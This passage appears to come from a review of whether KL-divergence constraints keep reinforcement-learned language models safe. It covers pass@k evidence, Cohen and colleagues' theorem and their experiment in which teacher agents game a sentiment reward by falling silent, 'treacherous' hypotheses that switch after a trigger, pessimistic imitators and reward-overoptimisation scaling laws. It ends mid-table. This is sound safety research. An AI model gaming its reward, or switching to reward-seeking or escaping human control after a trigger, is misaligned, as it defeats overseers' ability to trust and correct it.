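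The formula treats each question separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so practice on easier problems might make success on a hard one less rare. The model also samples each new batch of answers from its current policy, so an answer that was extremely unlikely at the start can gradually become likely enough to sample.

Real networks also tend to miss the ideal policy. Dymetman illustrates this with a model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is right if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model can look back only one symbol, so it cannot compare the last symbol with the first. At β = 0.5 it still spreads its output over about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2 it gives 97% of its output to 000, 111 and 222, although the ideal policy would give about half to the other six right sequences.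 At β = 0.1 it writes 000 97% of the time. A model that cannot represent the full range of right answers can still score well by memorising one of them, and a weak penalty does little to prevent this.

### The pass@k test

Researchers test whether training adds abilities by giving a trained model and its base model many attempts at each question and comparing the results. *Pass@k* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. If a base model has a 5% chance of solving each question on any attempt, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is 99.9%. If training produces a model that always solves four-fifths of the questions and never solves the rest, pass@1 rises to 80% but pass@128 falls to 80%.

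Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

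A base model might reach the right number by luck if it has enough attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest problems the models solved. In a set of grade-school problems, the base model solved 25 of these hardest questions, and at least one solution was valid for 24 of them. Luck is even less likely to explain success in programming, where the code has to pass every test.

They also found that the base model would have been likely to write the trained model's solutions. They checked only two problems, so this is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

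The KL penalty does not explain the pattern, which also appears in models trained without one. Most of the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested came from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which used a penalty. But the *DAPO* model and one from Liu and colleagues, both trained without a penalty, also started well ahead of their base models and fell behind as the number of attempts grew. In a direct comparison, adding a penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. That result seems to conflict with NVIDIA's finding that a penalty preserves variety, though NVIDIA used a weaker penalty and a different starting model, and measured how unpredictable the model's tokens were instead of the range of problems it could solve.

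Models trained without a penalty therefore still depended on their base models, and they did not learn to use everything those base models could do. Dymetman's ideal policy would solve on the first attempt every problem the base model could ever solve. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms with no penalty, and on new problems of the same kind as the training set, all six left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

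### Counting gains and losses

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models question by question, with up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and up to 16,384 at some puzzles. Several members of the team had also worked on NVIDIA's models. In the table, a question counts as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
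|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but the losses were small compared with the improvement in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model. Both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. By the two-outcome formula, a rise from 12% to 96% requires at least 1.9 nats per question on average. A fairly tight KL budget would therefore allow this kind of improvement if training used the budget efficiently.

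ProRL did seem to gain new abilities on a few tasks. On three types of puzzle, it kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts shown. According to the review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL's developers also reported lasting expansion of its abilities on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, and plateaus on others.

Wu and colleagues also measured the models' *perplexity* on solutions written by stronger systems. Perplexity is higher for less probable text, and its logarithm is the average number of nats of surprise per token. On AIME 2024 problems that neither model could solve, training made Claude Sonnet 4's solutions less probable, raising their perplexity from 8.8 under the starting model to 14.9 under ProRL, or from 2.2 to 2.7 nats per token. But on olympiad problems that only ProRL solved, training made the stronger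 systems' solutions more probable.

Training a model to imitate better solutions expanded the range of questions it could solve more dependably than reinforcement learning did. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same problems in two ways, by imitation of worked solutions and with the reinforcement learning method *DAPO*. Imitation maintained or increased the number of solvable questions on all six benchmarks, while *DAPO* reduced it on four. On a benchmark of science questions, *DAPO* scored 41% with one attempt and imitation scored 36%, but with 256 attempts imitation scored 67% and *DAPO* 55%. Yue and colleagues found a similar advantage for a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Reinforcement learning of this kind seems good at making a model reliable but rather poor at teaching it something new.

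### Replies from 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) objects that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains, because repeated training on problems a model already solves lowers the score. The paper shows that some problems a base model failed in all 256 attempts become solvable during training. This result alone is not conclusive, because a problem that the base model solves on average once in 200 attempts has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 256. The base model would therefore have solved some of these problems in another 256 attempts without any training.

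The paper's other experiment provides stronger evidence. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Training on easier problems could produce increasingly large declines. At least part of the lost range therefore comes from the choice of problems.

Tang and colleagues think both sides are right about different stages of training. They describe a "discovery" phase, in which their trillion-parameter model became able to solve new problems, followed by a long "sharpening" phase, in which it became more reliable on problems it could already solve. Most of the other evidence in the dispute comes from models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

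Studies of the networks' internals have not settled whether training creates new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features (patterns of activity associated with reasoning) that were inactive early in training and active by the end, and treats them as evidence of new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the model's outputs without reshaping how the network represents arithmetic errors. The two studies examined different things, and a feature that is inactive at first might still have been available to the base model on a rare good attempt.

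The most detailed case against new abilities comes from Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, who compared 20 released models with their starting points on physics and mathematics. Yang noticed that every score depends on a limit on answer length, since an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Yang therefore split each model's improvement into three parts:

- *finishing*: completing the answer within the limit
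- *reliability*: being right more often once finished
- *reach*: solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the same count in the other direction

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from models finishing their answers within the limit. Much of this disappeared when the starting models had more tokens. On the problems where training had helped most at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. Where the starting models already had enough tokens, most of the gain was in reliability.

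Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Eight failed attempts is a lenient standard for calling a problem out of reach, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts two times in three. This leniency probably inflates the number of apparent discoveries. Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of these wins held up after more attempts or a reading of the answers. However, all 20 models had started from systems that already reasoned at length, so the result is weaker evidence about training from a plain base model.

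### Superhuman results without new steps

The dispute depends partly on where one draws the line between rare and impossible. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as one in 2,700 (at 95% confidence), or it could be one in a trillion. The pass@k test cannot distinguish these two rates, but for a KL constraint they differ by about 20 nats.

This matters most for long tasks. In the earlier example of a task with 200 decisions, the base model succeeded so rarely that the task would almost certainly look impossible in a test with 16,384 attempts. Suppose training raises the success rate of each decision from 90% to 99.9%. The model now completes the task 82% of the time, at a minimum divergence of about 20 nats. It appears to have gained a new ability, although it could already perform every step. Training that only makes existing abilities reliable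 can therefore add much more capability than that description suggests.

Mathematics has since provided a clear case of superhuman performance. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" dates the proof to 18 October and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to the next day. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

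These systems surpassed human level, so a model that starts by predicting what people write can do better than people. This does not refute the narrower argument that a *tight* KL constraint keeps performance near the demonstrators' level. A finished proof does not show how strongly training penalised divergence, if it did at all, or how probable the proof was under the original base model. The models may have combined familiar steps with unusual reliability, in which case the divergence could be modest, or they may have found steps that no mathematician would have thought of, in which case it could be enormous.

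What developers publish about their penalties only partly fills this gap. Liu and colleagues and *DAPO* report using none, Tang and colleagues say at which stage they removed theirs, and NVIDIA gives its β and charts the divergence during training. *DAPO* said in 2025 that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key details of how they trained their reasoning models. Even a published β would not show how far a model has moved, because Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019 that runs with the same β can end at quite different divergences. A useful figure would be the divergence of whole answers from the original base model, measured across every stage of training and every reset.

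## Does staying close to an imitator of humans keep a system safe?

Developers cannot measure exactly how far a system has moved from human behaviour, because nobody knows how likely people are to take each action. They measure its distance from an imitator instead. Small errors in the imitator would matter little if the system only copied it, but reinforcement learning pushes the system towards whichever errors earn the most reward.

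### Close to the imitator but far from people

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with coins. Suppose the demonstrators behave like a coin that never lands heads, and the imitator like one that lands heads 1% of the time. The imitator fits the demonstrators very well by the usual measure, KL(demonstrators ‖ imitator), which is 0.01 nats per toss. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite because it sometimes lands heads and they never do.

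In the headline example, heads could stand for an outright fabrication, which the editors never print. If the imitator gives fabrications a 1% probability, a budget of 1 nat per morning lets the system print one on 36% of mornings.

Ordinary training does little to remove such an error. An imitator's training score depends on the probability it gives to what the demonstrators did, so giving a small probability to things they never do barely lowers the score. Cutting the probability of fabrications from 1% to zero would improve the score by only 0.01 nats per headline.

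A much better imitator would not necessarily push the 1% down towards zero. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that some inhuman behaviour stays surprisingly likely even with the best imitator they could define.

### Why a careful imitator cannot rule out simple behaviour

The theorem relies on a measure of simplicity called *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity. The description length of something is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a short description, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need about a million bits.

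The imitator in the theorem considers every program that could predict the demonstrators. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more. The imitator then raises the weight of programs that predicted the demonstrators' behaviour well, lowers the others, and averages all their predictions by weight. This method, Solomonoff induction, is an idealisation that no computer can carry out exactly.

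Suppose the news site's archive ends in 2029. On one hypothesis, the editors pick a plain headline nine times out of ten. On a second, they do the same until 2030 and then print whatever gets the most clicks. The second is implausible, but both fit the archive equally well, so data from before 2030 can't change their relative weights. The second hypothesis gets less weight only because its program is longer.

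The proof generalises this example:

1. Choose an event that has never happened and is easy to describe, such as the start of 2030.
2. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts near-optimal pursuit of the reward.
3. The variant is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe the event, the reward and a target for how much reward to earn, plus a fixed amount of code to search for a policy that reaches the target.
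4. The variant therefore starts with at least 1/2^Δ of the original program's weight. Because the two made identical predictions before the event, it still has that share when the event occurs.
5. This holds for every program, so at least 1/2^Δ of the imitator's total weight now predicts near-optimal pursuit of the reward.

The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 1/2^Δ of the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. The log-ratio between the two never exceeds Δ · ln 2, and neither does its average, so the policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at most 0.69 nats per extra bit. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2, but the inequality in its proof gives a multiplication.)

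This limit does not depend on how long the policy goes on pursuing the reward, because nearly all the divergence arises around the switch. Once the site has run a few click-maximising headlines in 2030, the imitator gives more weight to the click-maximising hypothesis and predicts more of them. A system with a lifetime KL budget could also imitate people faithfully until the event, using none of its budget, and then use all of it on the switch.

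The size of the limit in practice depends on Δ, for which Cohen and colleagues give no figure. They describe the fixed part as the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. They admit that the length of the reward target is harder to interpret, because the program needs the target multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. If Δ were 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, the limit would be 693 nats. A system allowed an average of 0.1 nats per action could reach that limit within 7,000 actions. A total budget of 20 nats corresponds to a Δ of only 29 bits, so the theorem might not apply to a budget that tight. Even then, the budget might not be safe, because the true divergence could be well below the limit.

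### What the theorem assumes

The theorem shows that a near-optimal policy can be close to the imitator, but not that such a policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues base the claim of harm on the results about misspecified rewards mentioned at the start. They consider a system that could permanently secure the highest possible reward only by unsafe means, such as escaping human control and setting its own reward, and that is clever enough to work this out. The theorem gives no reason for concern about a task where the best way to earn the reward is harmless.

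Cohen and colleagues describe their idealised imitator as the main limitation of the negative result. They defend it as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, and show that the problem appears in computable approximations as these approach the ideal. They cite Ilya Sutskever's suggestion that neural networks generalise well because they roughly share the imitator's bias towards short programs. If real networks have a different bias, the behaviour they fail to rule out may not be simple, but it could still be something no demonstrator would do.

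### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data does not appear in the limit on divergence. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. An archive that runs to 2030 rules out the start of 2030 as a possible trigger, but not the start of 2031 or the year 3000. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest event you first experienced last month with the simplest one you first experienced in your second month of life. The recent event is probably harder to describe, but not enormously so.

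They prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of the time elapsed. The proof uses dates much like those above. However late it is, some later moment has a very short description, just as "a trillion" is shorter to write than most smaller numbers.

The weakness of this proof is that the moment may not come until long after someone has switched the system off. Cohen and colleagues give a more practical comparison with self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions absent from even enormous datasets. This example seems more persuasive than the theorem as evidence of how often new situations arise, but it doesn't show how simple they are to describe.

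### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had learned only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy for the teacher. A separate program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

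The researchers gave the teacher a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation and built its network so that it could not exceed the budget. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10. One of the 10-nat agents earned much less reward than the others, and they discarded it as insufficiently trained, which left three agents at each budget.

The 20-nat agents learned to give empty replies. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated this silence as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so the agents could collect many of these half-points in one conversation. They also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. The 10-nat limit was too small for agents to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but they used almost all of it to make silence more likely.

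In both cases, most of the divergence came in the first few replies, when the teacher made the one-off switch to silence that the theorem describes. After several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence.

The researchers then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
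|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent and Mixtral | Mixtral, 85% of the time | Mixtral, 71% |
| 20-nat agent and Mixtral | Mixtral, 89% | Mixtral, 96% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82% | 10-nat agent, 86% |

The margins of error are two to five percentage points. The judge is an old model, but the conversations differ so much that its verdicts are easy to believe. In one conversation, the student says "I didn't want to bother you" and the teacher does not answer.

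Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents with the same total budgets on conversations of 512 tokens instead of 256, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. With 10 nats, empty replies were about as frequent as before. With 20 nats they became more frequent, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. The teacher also gave empty replies more often with 20 nats over 512 tokens than with 10 nats over 256, although both budgets allow the same average divergence per token.

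The researchers believe the agents moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. A policy that stays within 10 nats of a reference can be certain to do something only if the reference does it at least once in 22,000 times. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 contains a teacher who keeps ignoring the student. Their reasoning is sound for an agent that is always silent. For an agent that fell silent in only half of its conversations, the same conclusion would hold only if fewer than one in about two billion real conversations contained such a teacher. Nobody can check these rates directly, because the true probabilities of human conversation are unknown.

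The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple pattern and keep it there with little KL divergence from it. It does not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple *because* they are near-optimal. Silence probably does earn close to the highest possible reward here, but it would be simple under any reward. The agents also changed course without waiting for a new event, and the result was rude rather than dangerous. The experiment cannot show whether Mixtral gives silence some probability because of something like reasonable caution or because of an ordinary modelling error, although an optimiser could exploit either.

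### Is the imitator dangerous by itself?

Mixtral rarely produces such a silent teacher in ordinary sampling, because the behaviour is unlikely. The problem arises when training for a reward makes that behaviour more likely. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter therefore argue that an advanced system trained purely to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be an obviously poor imitation.

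Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, is less confident that imitation is safe. People plan, so a good imitator will probably learn some form of planning, and it may learn it slightly wrong. For example, a person might plan a few years ahead towards limited goals, while the imitator learns to plan without either limit. Krueger is very uncertain about this and notes that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless. If the worry is correct, an imitator would be a poor reference policy even before anyone added a reward.

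### An imitator that takes the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. For each action, the pessimistic imitator takes the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrators gives, rather than averaging over the hypotheses. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a demonstrator what to do.

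Suppose three hypotheses about the editors remain plausible and have equal weight.

| | Plain | Lurid | Fabricated | Ask an editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Hypothesis B | 85% | 14% | 1% | – |
| Hypothesis C | 94% | 6% | 0% | – |
| Ordinary imitator (average) | 89.7% | 10% | 0.3% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator (minimum) | 85% | 6% | 0% | 9% |

The ordinary imitator assigns fabrications a small probability because hypothesis B does, and an optimiser can increase that probability. The pessimistic imitator assigns them zero probability because two plausible hypotheses rule them out. Cohen and colleagues describe this change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

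The proof that this works is short. Let μ(a) be the true probability that the demonstrators take action a, and ν(a) the pessimistic imitator's. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, then ν(a) is at most μ(a), because a minimum cannot exceed any member of the set. For a new policy π, it follows that

ln( π(a) / ν(a) ) ≥ ln( π(a) / μ(a) ) for every action a.

Averaging both sides over the new policy's actions gives

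KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ).

Any policy within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrators. If the demonstrators would never take an action a, then μ(a) is zero, so ν(a) is zero too, and no finite budget allows that action.

The proof requires the true hypothesis to stay on the plausible list. The imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true hypothesis stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million, designers who want 99% confidence must set α to one in 100 million or less. A smaller α is safer, but it keeps more hypotheses on the list, which lowers the minimums and leads to more questions.

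### What the remedy costs

The pessimistic imitator restores closeness to the demonstrators, but a KL limit of 5 nats could still let the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster rise to 41%.

The pessimistic imitator also leaves less room for useful behaviour. Suppose a brilliant move has a probability of one in 10,000 under one plausible hypothesis, one in a million under another and one in a billion under a third. If the three have equal weight, an ordinary imitator averages them to about one in 30,000, and making the move every time requires a KL divergence of 10.3 nats. The pessimistic imitator uses one in a billion, which raises this to 20.7 nats. If any plausible hypothesis gives the move a probability of zero, the system can never make it without asking. The rule restricts both brilliant and terrible moves, as a quantilizer's cap does.

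Asking questions also interrupts the system's work. In the headline example, the system has to stop and ask on 9% of mornings if it only imitates. If it had to act every morning, it would diverge from the pessimistic imitator by at least ln(1/0.91) ≈ 0.09 nats a morning, or 34 nats a year, even if it did nothing to raise clicks. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the system decline to act, and suggest giving unfinished work a utility of zero so that it has a reason to act whenever its budget allows.

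It is also unclear how useful the answers would be when the system is working on a problem nobody knows how to solve. A researcher can say what they would try next in the search for a malaria cure, but that may be no better than what people are already doing. People can recognise a cure even if the steps that led to it were strange, so a reward may remain a good guide well beyond the point where human behaviour is no longer useful.

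Nobody knows a practical way to build the pessimistic imitator. Its guarantees assume that its hypotheses include the true description of the demonstrators, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many contexts. They also have no general method for choosing α. Developers could approximate the list of plausible hypotheses by training several imitators and taking the minimum of their predictions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which a system became more robust by deferring to the demonstrator when such an ensemble disagreed. But the environment in that experiment could restart after a mistake. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda are reluctant to endorse ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, because all the members could share the same error.

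### How often would it have to ask?

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the idea on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The imitator considered about half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. The plausible hypotheses could differ widely about what the agent would recommend. In one case they gave one combination of features probabilities from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used the lowest, 11%.

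The simulation ran for 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 required a recommendation. Across 20 runs, the imitator requested help an average of 487 times, or on about 4% of recommendations. No client left, although they would have if the recommendations had clearly stopped matching their tastes.

The proven guarantee is much weaker. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the probability of asking at each step is cubed and summed over all time, the expected total is finite. Questions must therefore become rarer, although they may never stop. For the travel agent, the formula limits this total to about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all hypotheses start with equal weight. A system that asked at every one of the 32,768 steps would have a total of only 32,768, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of how much human help a real system would need.

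This became the main point of dispute when Cohen announced the work in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a case with N hypotheses, only one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, every wrong hypothesis implies that the same catastrophic action is right. On each of the others, a different wrong hypothesis implies that the right action would be catastrophic. The system cannot tell which decision is dangerous, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions could therefore grow in proportion to 1/w, and w may be extremely small for a hypothesis as complicated as a full description of a person.

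Cohen replied that most wrong hypotheses would make mistakes early and often, so each answer would eliminate a large share of them and the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. The exceptions are what Cohen and Christiano call *treacherous* hypotheses, which predict the demonstrators perfectly until some important moment and then predict something harmful. Cohen expected many of these to make their harmful predictions at the same few moments, so that a single question would expose them. Christiano objected that a competent treacherous hypothesis would predict something harmful only when the system was unlikely to ask.

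They also disagreed about how much weight such hypotheses should get. Cohen argued that a treacherous program has to compute what the demonstrators would do and also when to deviate, so it should be longer than the honest program it contains. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. In a system whose hypotheses are a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the honest one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous rival. The honest hypothesis would then have 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight than the rival, and the method would be unworkable if the number of questions grew in proportion.

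Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed asking less often. In her simplified setting there are two possible actions, and treacherous hypotheses have a combined starting weight of at most ε. If the hypotheses favouring one action outweigh those favouring the other by more than ε, the treacherous ones cannot have decided the outcome, so the system can act. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ, where δ is the smallest weight the true hypothesis could have. Christiano agreed that this settles the matter for demonstrators who always act the same way in the same situation, but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also asked whether pausing for help is always safe, since many systems might stop at the same moment.

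Another commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained system as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. He withdrew the objection after others explained that the Bayesian reasoning represents the training process, which can still select a treacherous hypothesis. He still thought that most of the danger comes from the ways real training differs from ideal Bayesian updating. That concern applies equally to the pessimistic imitator and to the theorem about the ordinary one, because both idealise the learner in the same way.

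### Handing over control when something new happens

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the KL constraint but keeps the idea of asking for help. Its agent maximises reward almost all the time. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers lead it to believe that a reward of −L is also possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. Whenever its expected average reward falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor, which can be a person or a trusted AI system.

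With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 from then on is enough to trigger the handover. Such a chance arises for the same reason that the KL constraint failed. When a simple, unprecedented event occurs, an open-minded learner cannot rule out that everything changes afterwards. The ordinary imitator then allows for people starting to maximise reward, which an optimiser exploits, whereas Ebtekar and Cohen's agent stops because it allows for terrible rewards.

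They prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never cause a given simple event unless a mentor has caused it first. Each additional bit in the event's description doubles the L required. The agent also starts sessions with a mentor at random times, to learn strategies it would not have tried alone. The chance of starting one falls to 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. Over time, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on nearly all steps.

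This design is also theoretical, and no computer can run it exactly. The agent does not distinguish good new events from bad ones, so a large enough L will also prevent it from reaching a simply described achievement that is beyond all of its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, provided that someone can verify that they are safe. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took control of the original might then be unable to stop the successor.

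## How do safety and performance change with the strength of the constraint?

Cohen and colleagues found that their teacher agent behaved worse with a KL budget of 20 nats than with 10, but two budgets are too few to show how true utility changes as the constraint loosens. Plotting the full curve requires judging outputs at many divergences, which is expensive if people do the judging. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second model as the judge instead, and later studies have copied this design.

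### A rise, a peak and a decline

The researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters as a stand-in for true utility. It labelled the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

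Two simple formulas fit the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain is

d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n, and

d · (a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here, a describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later. Under the first formula, the gain disappears when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Under the second, it disappears at 7.4 times the peak value, so a gain that peaks at 10 nats would be gone at 74. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing runs of up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it still fit a later run of up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

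Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked at a greater divergence and reached a higher value. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. The size of the model being optimised mattered much less. Versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a divergence budget tuned for reinforcement learning could take best-of-n well past its peak.

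Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. The penalty made the model stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much as ending training early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, developers can use a KL penalty to limit how far the model moves along the curve, but they need a better proxy to get a higher gold score at the same divergence.

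Collecting new comparisons during training and fitting a new reward model to them can improve the proxy. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances d add up, the formula for reinforcement learning implies that k rounds multiply the peak gain by k and the divergence at that peak by k². The researchers expect this pattern to break down after some number of rounds.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted quality, as judged by GPT-4, well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. The paper also reports that models with a smaller KL budget exaggerated simple features such as length more, so a tight budget does not prevent every kind of overoptimisation.

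### How much data a budget needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed true utilities with standard deviation σ, and the gain in true utility is at most

σ · √(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

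where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL part is the familiar square-root bound. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and reveal nothing about the rest. Even the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution lies only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average.

With a million comparisons and p at one in a thousand, the bound reaches its maximum of 3.9 standard deviations at a divergence of 7.6 nats. With ten million comparisons, it reaches a maximum of 4.5 standard deviations at 9.9 nats. Developers who want to allow a little more divergence therefore need many times more data.

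To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. But ln M also explained 99%, and √(ln M) fit only slightly better for the larger proxies, so the experiment shows that the gain grows very slowly but doesn't establish the exact formula. The pattern was similar when random noise changed a third of the labels. However, the researchers only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, with at most 8,192 per prompt, and did not train any policies.

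Their theory predicts a plateau, whereas Gao and colleagues saw a decline. The results differ because the theory assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, so optimising it further neither helps nor hurts. A real reward model can be systematically wrong about unfamiliar answers. A partial remedy is to optimise less sharply, as in the soft version of best-of-n that Aminian and colleagues studied. It picks one of the n answers at random, giving those with higher scores a greater chance. This reduced overoptimisation, especially when the proxy was poor.

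### Why the shape of the errors matters

Suppose the proxy reward is the true utility plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Optimising the proxy then raises the utility and the error equally. With a KL limit of 2 nats, true utility can rise by 1.4 standard deviations, compared with 2 under a perfect reward. With a limit of 8 nats, it can rise by 2.8 instead of 4. Because this kind of error makes true utility rise more slowly but never makes it fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that some other kind must have caused the decline they saw.

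A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL constraint can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the reference policy produces an output with an error of at least t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case. A new policy can raise the average proxy reward by 10 points if it produces such outputs a fraction 10/t of the time and otherwise behaves as before.

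| Size of error t | How often the new policy makes it | Divergence, heavy tail (nats) | Divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
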